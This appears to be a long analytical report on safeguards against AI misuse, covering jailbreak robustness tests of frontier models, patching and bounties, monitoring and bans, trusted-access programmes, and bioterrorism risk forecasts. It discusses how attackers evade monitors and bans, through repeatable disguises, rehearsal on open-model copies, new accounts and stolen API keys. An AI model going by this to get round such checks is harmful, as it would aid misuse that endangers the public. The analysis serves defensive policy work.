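Progress has also been uneven. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of testers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours to break, while those for other harmful subjects took 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance between models. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

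In 2026, testers still found jailbreaks within hours, at least in cybersecurity. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

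The next model, GPT-5.6, had the same problem before its launch. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarizes OpenAI's safety document, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced them and fixed the ones it knew about before release.

Those repairs may have helped. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, so an attacker able to switch models would spend far less.

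Even $14,000 would not necessarily stop a lone novice, who may have almost $30,000 under Clymer and colleagues' definition. But FAR.AI's figure is a lower limit, and a universal jailbreak for those two models could cost much more.

### Worse answers from a jailbroken model

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a jailbreak, 49 per cent with one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent with another. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

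Such losses compound when a plan has several steps. If the model were equally accurate on each of five answers and its errors were independent, the chance that all five were correct would be 22 per cent normally, 2.8 per cent under the milder jailbreak and 0.4 per cent under the more damaging one. A jailbreak that defeats the filters completely could therefore still leave an attacker with far less help than an unprotected model would give.

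But developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between the two jailbreaks as a sign that attackers could probably find others that do less damage to the model's performance. The UK AI Security Institute says the forbidden information it extracted with its universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve its performance on public tests of hacking skill.

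### Patching and bounties

Even if jailbreaks are inevitable, a developer can limit how long each one works. Clymer and colleagues imagine a company that adds every jailbreak it learns of to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. They suppose a novice can use at most three answers a day, because the novice spends the rest of the day on other work for the attack.

Under those assumptions, someone who needs 40 answers could get all of them from a single jailbreak that lasted a month. With daily updates, even a universal jailbreak would yield only a few answers before it was patched, so the same person would need at least 14 different jailbreaks, each unknown to the developer when first used. Fast patching works only if the developer notices the jailbreak, and an attacker who finds one privately has a strong incentive to hide it.

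Daily patching protects less well against cyberattacks, because an AI agent can make thousands of requests in a day, and the agent in the Argentine attack needed only 90 minutes.

Claude Fable 5 shows how long a repair can take. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, according to CybersecAsia, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, and the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive of the model's safety document.

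Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The repair therefore took up to 19 days, which is much slower than the daily updates that Clymer and colleagues imagine but within their one-month limit. Attackers could not use the public model in the meantime. The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how long someone would need to find a different one.

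It can also be unclear whether a jailbreak is serious enough to need a repair. In a separate case that week, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic published its severity scale partly so that companies and governments could discuss such cases in the same terms.

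Bounties pay people for reporting jailbreaks, which gives them a reason not to publish what they find. In the example with 10,000 hobbyists, if a bounty persuaded nine in ten finders to report privately, the expected number of published jailbreaks would fall from ten to one, the same effect as making jailbreaks ten times harder to find. The developer would also learn what to fix. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5.

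Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. The seller can still sell the same jailbreak to others, so the purchase helps only if the developer patches the vulnerability quickly.

Paid testing is informative only if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than their peers, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers should also be free to buy jailbreaks and search the internet for them, as an attacker would.

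The safety documents companies published in September 2026 report progress, but in terms that are hard to convert into hours of attacker effort. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with older jailbreaks, which should catch the kind of failure that Struppek and colleagues found in DeepSeek's model. Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its scale. Jailbreaks of high or medium severity could still exist.

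Anthropic has also temporarily widened the safety margin for Opus 5.5, so its filters block more requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more harmful ones. The company plans to make the filters more accurate in the meantime.

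## Access controls, monitoring and bans

An attacker with a working jailbreak can keep using a model until someone notices. Access controls and monitoring don't rely on the model's refusals. Access controls reduce the number of people who can try to misuse the model, and monitoring lets developers ban people who have already started.

### Detection over many queries

A monitor that misses most harmful queries can still stop a long project. Let d be the chance that a harmful query leads to a ban, and suppose a task needs m queries. If every query carries the same independent risk, then:

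chance of finishing before a ban = (1 − d)^m

If each query carries a 5 per cent chance of a ban, an attacker finishes a 10-query task 60 per cent of the time but a 100-query task only 0.6 per cent of the time. Unlike a refusal, which lets the attacker ask again, a ban ends the attempt.

| Chance of a ban per query | Finishes 10 queries | Finishes 100 queries | Finishes 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
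| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |

An attacker's chance of finishing a task that needs m answers has an elasticity of exactly m with respect to 1 − d, the share of harmful queries that escape a ban. A monitor that catches 5 per cent of harmful queries therefore cuts that chance by a proportional 5 per cent if the task needs one answer, but by 99.4 per cent if it needs 100.

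This assumes the ban is immediate. If staff take a day to review a suspicious conversation, an AI agent that sends thousands of queries an hour will finish before the ban. A late ban matters less in biology, because someone with all the answers still needs weeks of laboratory work, during which the police can arrest them.

### A new account after every ban

Bans lose much of their effect if the attacker can open another account. Suppose an attacker has 100 accounts and tries the 100-query task from the beginning with each. Each account has a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing, but there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will.

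Even that is too optimistic, because an attacker can keep the answers from a banned account and use the next account to get the rest. The last column below assumes that the attacker keeps every earlier answer and gets no answer to a query that triggers a ban.

| Number of accounts | Chance of finishing if starting again each time | Chance of finishing if keeping earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
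| 4 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 45% | almost 100% |

An attacker who keeps the answers needs only about six accounts on average. Bans therefore need identity checks so that the developer can recognize a banned person under a new name.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes an early check of this kind. Organizations that wanted OpenAI's most advanced models had to verify themselves with a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. This would limit an attacker with one ID to the case in the second row of the table. If a developer also rejected the IDs of people it had banned, the attacker would be limited to the case in the first row.

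The number of bans is a poor measure of how many people a developer has stopped. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, most of them presumably far from catastrophic, and it counts accounts rather than people. If each banned person had opened six accounts, the total would be about 240,000 people.

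### Greenblatt's plan for biology

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is built around cumulative detection. It assumes that attackers will be able to jailbreak any single model, and that would-be bioterrorists who are not top experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers, the equivalent of many hours of advice.

Under the plan, a developer removes virology and similar subjects from its main model's training data. It offers a second model, trained on biology, only to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport. The second model might cost five times as much, which would help pay for the safeguards and discourage people from using it for work unrelated to biology.

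Several AI monitors check each conversation with the biology model. Some see only the question, some only the answer, and others a paraphrase, so one trick is less likely to fool them all. Human experts then read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 0.1 or 1 per cent of the total. If they find someone seeking a biological weapon, the developer bans that person permanently and tells the FBI. Trying to jailbreak the model is also grounds for a ban.

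Greenblatt uses the example above, in which a 5 per cent chance of detection per query catches 99.4 per cent of attackers before they finish 100 queries. He then considers what happens if more than 200 people try. With exactly 200, an average of 1.2 would finish and there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one would, so a safeguard that stops almost every individual could still fail.

He proposes responding to the number of people caught: if more than three FBI investigations were open at once, the developer would shut down the biology model or make the monitoring much more reliable. If the 200 attackers came one after another and every investigation stayed open, the developer would act after the fourth, when the chance that someone had already finished would be only about 2 per cent. If all 200 started in the same week, the developer might act too late.

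The plan depends heavily on how many queries an attacker needs. In a footnote, Greenblatt allows that a model might occasionally give answers so good that between one and 30 of them would be dangerous. He thinks so few answers are unlikely to help much with bioterrorism but acknowledges that others might disagree. An attacker who needed 30 answers would finish 21 per cent of the time, and one who needed five would finish 77 per cent.

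### Why cybercrime is different

Greenblatt doesn't think a developer could keep hacking ability out of its main model, and he accepts that it might not be able to demand identification from every customer. But he argues that safeguards against cybercrime can also be less reliable. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. To keep the damage below $100 million, it might be enough to hold harmful queries below 100,000, assuming each does about $1,000 of damage.

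When harm accumulates with each query, better detection reduces it roughly in proportion. If each harmful query has a probability d of triggering a ban, an account that continues until it is banned sends 1/d of them on average. That is 100 queries if d is 1 per cent and 50 if d is 2 per cent, so doubling the detection rate halves the damage per account. For a bioweapon task that needs 100 queries, the same improvement cuts the chance of finishing before a ban from 37 to 13 per cent, or by nearly two thirds.

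The contrast is weaker now than it was in 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A single intrusion into a power grid could be a catastrophe. Such an attack would be a task to finish, like building a bioweapon, but reviewers would have hours instead of weeks to interrupt it.

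### Monitors that attackers can fool

Critics replied that the monitors are AI models too, and that attacks on such detectors often succeed at least half the time. That alone doesn't defeat the plan, because Greenblatt's example requires the monitors to catch attackers only 5 per cent of the time.

The calculation fails if the same attackers evade detection every time. Suppose half of them have a disguise that always works, and each harmful query from the other half has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a ban. The average detection rate is still 5 per cent, but about 50 per cent of attackers finish the 100-query task instead of 0.6 per cent. As with layers of safeguards that share a weakness, better detection of the other half would leave the share who finish almost unchanged.

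Greenblatt expects such disguises to be hard to find because attackers can't practise safely on the real system. Each failure risks a ban, and they learn that a disguise has failed only when they are banned. They could still rehearse on a copy of the system built from open models, so he would let his testers do the same. His standard is that several teams of biology and AI experts should be unable to ask roughly 50 varied harmful questions without a very high chance of detection. A monitor with an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting each harmful query would catch 92 per cent of teams that asked 50.

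This is a better test than the average detection rate because it would reveal a disguise that works repeatedly, provided the testers are as inventive as the attackers. It does not address open-weight models, which Greenblatt excludes from the plan.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose 10,000 scientists and one attacker each ask a biology model 100 questions. A monitor flags 5 per cent of the attacker's questions and 0.1 per cent of the scientists'. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and five true ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is correct. About 950 scientists set off at least one alarm, so a developer that automatically banned everyone who was flagged would lose nearly a tenth of its legitimate customers to stop one attacker.

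Human review greatly improves the trade-off. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, about ten scientists would lose access. Another option is to ban people only after a second alarm.

| Rule | Scientists banned | Attacker finishes 100 queries | Attacker finishes 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after one alarm | 952 | 0.6% | 60% |
| Ban after two alarms | 46 | 3.7% | 91% |

The second rule spares most of the scientists and still stops 96 per cent of attackers who need 100 answers, but it is nearly useless against those who need only a few.

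In practice, false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same few people, such as virologists, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. A rule that requires two alarms before a ban would protect these people least.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. In the second half of 2025, banned users made 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans. That is 3.3 per cent of appeals and about 0.1 per cent of all bans. The true error rate could be higher, because some wrongly banned users will switch to another company's model instead of appealing.

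### Who can pass a check

An identity check alone excludes hardly anyone, since most would-be attackers have a passport. Wybitul values such checks, which cost less than $2 per user, mainly because they deter people and leave a record for investigators.

For more dangerous subjects, Wybitul would require a credential that is harder to get, such as a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. The model would refuse ambiguous requests in those subjects from users without one. An attacker without the credential could not get the information by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, because each question would require the same credential.

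In Righetti's scenario for lone attackers, a future AI system raises expected attacks about sevenfold, mostly by helping people who are not biologists. On his estimates, if only the 150,000 biologists with doctorates could use the system for biology, and everyone else returned to their earlier level of risk, expected attacks would fall by about 75 per cent.

That is a large reduction, but the check would have excluded more than 99.9 per cent of the 220 million people in the estimate. The reduction is proportionally smaller than the share of people excluded because those who remain are the most dangerous. Biologists would account for about 86 per cent of the remaining attacks.

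Access checks and monitoring are also less likely to stop an insider. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, could have passed a check of identity and employer, and his questions about anthrax would have looked like part of his job. If each harmful query from an insider had a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a ban, instead of 5 per cent, the insider would have a 61 per cent chance of completing a task that required 100 such queries without being banned.

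Background checks and approval of specific projects may help. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organization and what they intend to do. Reviewers can compare these answers with the questions applicants later ask, though a careful insider would propose a project that fits those questions.

### Stolen and shared accounts

People who cannot get a verified account have a reason to use someone else's. Anthropic found that criminals who broke into several companies had stolen API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have stopped them.

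Developers now try to tie access to a person or device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that OpenAI checks a person's identity once, then relies on a credential stored on a physical device to protect later logins. Anthropic makes members of its cybersecurity programme replace API keys at least every seven days. That rule would have cut the thieves' three weeks of use to at most one if they had been unable to steal the replacement key, but it would do little against an attack that takes three hours.

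Some people share access without stealing anything. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biological work that might help to develop weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the researchers had concealed their location and purpose. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from countries where it does not offer its models, including China, were still getting access by setting up subsidiaries abroad.

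A limit on the number of verified users does little to restrict access if one verified business passes the model on to thousands of unverified people. The terms of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme prohibit resale, and OpenAI makes most customers pay any third-party claims that result from misuse of their access. This gives a company a reason to guard its accounts, but it won't deter a thief, or someone inside the company who does not expect to survive the attack.

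### Trusted access in late 2026

The largest published programmes cover cybersecurity. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, but its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access with fewer restrictions for professionals. The company's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions for access.

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
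|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations only | 25 | None |

The first tier is for work such as analysing malicious software. The second allows authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, and the third extends such attacks to critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for the third with the US government. The two upper tiers require background checks, and every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Members must generally let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring, though some organizations are exempt.

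OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for organizations, with a few exceptions. Only Red users can get fewer refusals from the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and access to the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. The reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them, and some safeguards remain after that.

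OpenAI restricts access to the whole of GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life sciences research and introduced in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) states that eligible organizations worldwide could use it from September.

A little evidence suggests that the restrictions on the strongest models work. Of the malicious uses Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026, only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The rest involved its less capable models. But Fable 5 was public for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

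### Releasing a model to a few organizations

A developer can also first give a new model to very few users. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only about 40 organizations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Tomolia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that by June the programme, Project Glasswing, was growing from about 50 partners to about 200.

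Suppose 200 organizations each gave 75 people access, and one user in a million would succeed in using the model to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of successes among these 15,000 people is 0.015, so halving the number of users would halve the risk. Bostrom noted the same effect for screening early users of a dangerous technology. With a million users, halving the number would cut the risk by 38 per cent. With 100 million, it would make no noticeable difference. A restricted release therefore works best when it is very restricted, and a developer that gradually widens access loses most of the protection well before the model is public.

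Governments have also decided who gets access. The US order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered Mythos 5. It applied only to foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. DW reported that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying, which suggests it could not quickly tell whom the order covered. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

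Nationality is a crude basis for deciding who gets access. A ban on foreigners excludes most of the world's legitimate users along with foreign attackers, and it leaves every domestic attacker in place. If attackers were as common among foreigners as among Americans, the ban would reduce the number of attackers only by the same proportion as the number of users.

### What legitimate users pay

Wybitul estimates that even a badly designed system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect at most 0.85 per cent of queries. As with wrongful refusals, most of the burden falls on people in a few fields. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic planned to use trusted access to help the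 virologists and toxicologists whose work Fable 5 still barred.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that a user may have to hand over a scan of an ID, a photo or video, and a template of their face. A leak would be damaging if this data were linked to a record of everything the person has asked. Wybitul notes that some countries don't issue the certificates a developer might ask for, and suggests manual approval for researchers who live there.

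Small companies can find it harder to qualify for access than large ones. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a small testing firm without recognized industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

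Restricting access to a model can also add to the risk by delaying repairs. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Tomolia. An organization that waits weeks for approval leaves its own flaws open for that long, and an attacker with a cheap open model may find them first. Suppose a restriction halves the number of attackers who can use a model but also delays repairs, so that each remaining attacker is 50 per cent more likely to succeed. Expected successes would then fall by only a quarter.

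## What the bioterrorism evidence says about the size of the effect

Stopping half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed cuts the risk by about half only if successful attacks are rare. Researchers have studied that rarity most closely for biological attacks.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They put the same question to 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent.

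The researchers then asked how this risk would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain levels of skill. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

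Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate was also 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader event that included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. But they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

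The next table shows how halving the expected number of successes, λ, would change the ten-year risk under each estimate. The last row uses the top of Righetti's 90 per cent range for epidemics that are started by lone attackers and kill more than 10,000 people, in the scenario with a future AI system.

| Annual risk | Estimate | Ten-year risk | After halving λ | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
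| 0.005% | Lower quartile of the later panel | 0.05% | 0.025% | 50% |
| 0.3% | Median expert, baseline | 3.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 1% | Upper quartile of the later panel | 9.6% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1.5% | Median expert, if AI matches the virologists | 14% | 7.3% | 48% |
| 12.75% | Top of Righetti's range | 74% | 49% | 34% |

On every estimate except the last, the risk falls nearly in proportion to λ. People whose estimates of the danger differ 300-fold should therefore agree that halving λ would roughly halve the risk, at least over a decade. Over a century at 1.5 per cent a year, halving λ would cut the risk by only about a third, from 78 to 53 per cent.

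Righetti's central estimate for the AI scenario is 1.05 per cent a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his model and put the figure at 0.6 per cent, with a range up to 3.3 per cent. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Even at 3.3 per cent a year, halving λ would cut the ten-year risk by 46 per cent.

Halving λ reduces the risk by a smaller proportion when the true rate is uncertain. If there were a one in ten chance that the annual risk was 12.75 per cent and a nine in ten chance that it was 0.3 per cent, the average would be about 1.5 per cent. Halving λ would then cut the ten-year risk from 10.1 to 6.3 per cent. That is a fall of 38 per cent, compared with 48 per cent if the annual risk were known to be about 1.5 per cent, because most of the risk would come from the case in which attacks are common.

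Parry and colleagues also count outbreaks from accidental laboratory escapes as human-caused, and stopping bad actors would not prevent those. If half of a 0.3 per cent risk came from accidents, halving successful attacks would cut the total by only a quarter. If AI then raised the total to 1.5 per cent entirely through deliberate attacks, the same halving would cut it by 45 per cent.

### What the experts thought safeguards would achieve

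Williams and colleagues also asked experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if major economies made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. If AI enabled only 10 per cent of non-experts, the experts thought these two measures together would bring the risk close to the baseline.

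A fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent removes about two thirds of the total risk and nine tenths of the risk AI had added. But the forecast assumes very thorough safeguards. Nobody could download a leading model, and no supplier in a major economy could legally skip screening. Otherwise, an attacker's two main ways around the safeguards would be to download a model or to buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

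Neither assumption held in 2026. Open-weight models trailed the leading models by only a few months, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted early in the year that US law did not require anyone to screen DNA orders. If half the attackers the safeguards would have stopped could find an equally good model or supplier, the risk would fall only to about 0.8 per cent.

The survey also suggests that the people who are easiest to stop would contribute little to the risk. Righetti used its median answers to work out which science and engineering graduates would succeed in making a virus without AI. Those willing to work for at least six months accounted for 85 per cent of the expected successes, and those willing to work for at least a year for 63 per cent. A safeguard that stopped everyone who would give up within six months would therefore prevent only 15 per cent of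 the successes in this group.

### A trial with 153 novices

Forecasters had to guess how much AI helps an untrained person in a laboratory, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

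Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. It was designed for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates observed, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

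Other results favoured AI. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

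The group without AI also shows roughly what novices could do if every model refused every request. If AI raises success 1.4-fold, perfect refusals would cut novices' success at a typical task by about 30 per cent. The cut would be 62 per cent at the top of the interval, while at the bottom refusals would increase success, because AI would have been hindering novices. A safeguard that denied AI to half of the novices would cut success by half as much, or about 15 per cent on the central estimate.

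The models often gave incorrect technical details, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize them. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

AI could be more or less useful to an attacker than it was to the trial's participants. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so the trial did not measure whether AI helps people set up a laboratory or avoid attention. Each participant had at most 156 hours, but the experts in the earlier survey expected most successes to come from people who would persist for a year. The trial could not measure how much AI helps such people.

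### How the forecasters reacted

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict them. The median forecast was a 12 per cent success rate without AI and 27 per cent with it.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, though with only 17 of them the difference could be due to chance. They may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner.

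Of the 65 panel members who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The earlier figure of 1.5 per cent looks too high as an estimate of the risk in 2025. Experts gave that figure on the condition that AI matched the best virologists on a written test, which o3 had done. But the novices in the trial could use o3, among other models, and still did no better at the core tasks. A later panel, surveyed after o3 had passed the test, gave a much lower median. The two surveys are only roughly comparable because they used different panels and slightly different definitions.

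The two panels therefore erred in opposite directions. Most of the first panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a test, and most of the second expected mid-2025 models to help novices in a laboratory far more than they did. This is a reason to treat test scores as a poor substitute for trials.

### Why a fivefold uplift went with a doubling of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the others succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

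It is wrong to read the panel's first answer as an elasticity, because the panel was not estimating the effect of changing only novices' success in the laboratory. That reading would give an elasticity of about 0.5, which would mean that halving novices' success cuts the risk of an outbreak by about 30 per cent.

From a fivefold uplift in a trial, forecasters would infer that AI had become much better at biology, and so was probably also helping trained scientists and states. They might also expect governments to respond with stronger defences, which would hold their forecasts down. A safeguard that stopped novices from using AI would not change how much AI helped scientists and states, or how strong governments' defences were.

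Much of the outbreak risk also comes from sources other than novices. Suppose novices account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, and experts, states and accidents account for the other 0.2. If novices became five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, the total would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 per cent, which is the panel's median. If their chance of success rose tenfold, from 5 to 50 per cent, the total would be 1.2 per cent, close to the panel's 1.3.

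The forecasts are therefore compatible with the risk from novices being proportional to their success. In that example, halving novices' success would cut the total risk by 17 per cent at the starting level and by 36 per cent after the fivefold rise. The panel did not say it reasoned this way, and other explanations would fit the same two numbers.

### Evidence on newer models

More recent models do better on computer-based biology tasks than the trial might suggest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on such tasks. A biological attack takes more than knowing what to do, but gaining that knowledge once took years of study.

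People with training may gain more from AI than novices do. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

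If experts gain the most from AI, a safeguard that works mainly on novices will remove a smaller share of the added risk. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were still more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

These newer results don't replace a laboratory trial. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates to the real world. After seeing the 2025 results, the panel expected the AI group's success rate to be 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent if they repeated it in 2030. The 2030 figure could easily be too low, given how badly forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress on written tests.

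### Few attacks and fewer deaths

Recorded bioterrorism is rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a review that found 24 biocrimes (attacks with a personal motive) between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many such incidents were hoaxes or threats. The biocrimes killed one person, and the only bioterrorism deaths were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters.

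States have killed far more people with disease than terrorists and criminals have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of confirmed or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. One Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Removing half of the terrorists and criminals would hardly have changed the total number of deaths.

A long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. No known deliberate release in the past 50 years has killed 100,000 people. The chance of 50 years without such an attack is 86 per cent at a constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year, and 47 per cent at 1.5 per cent a year. The record is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower estimate, so it is only weak evidence for that estimate over the higher one.

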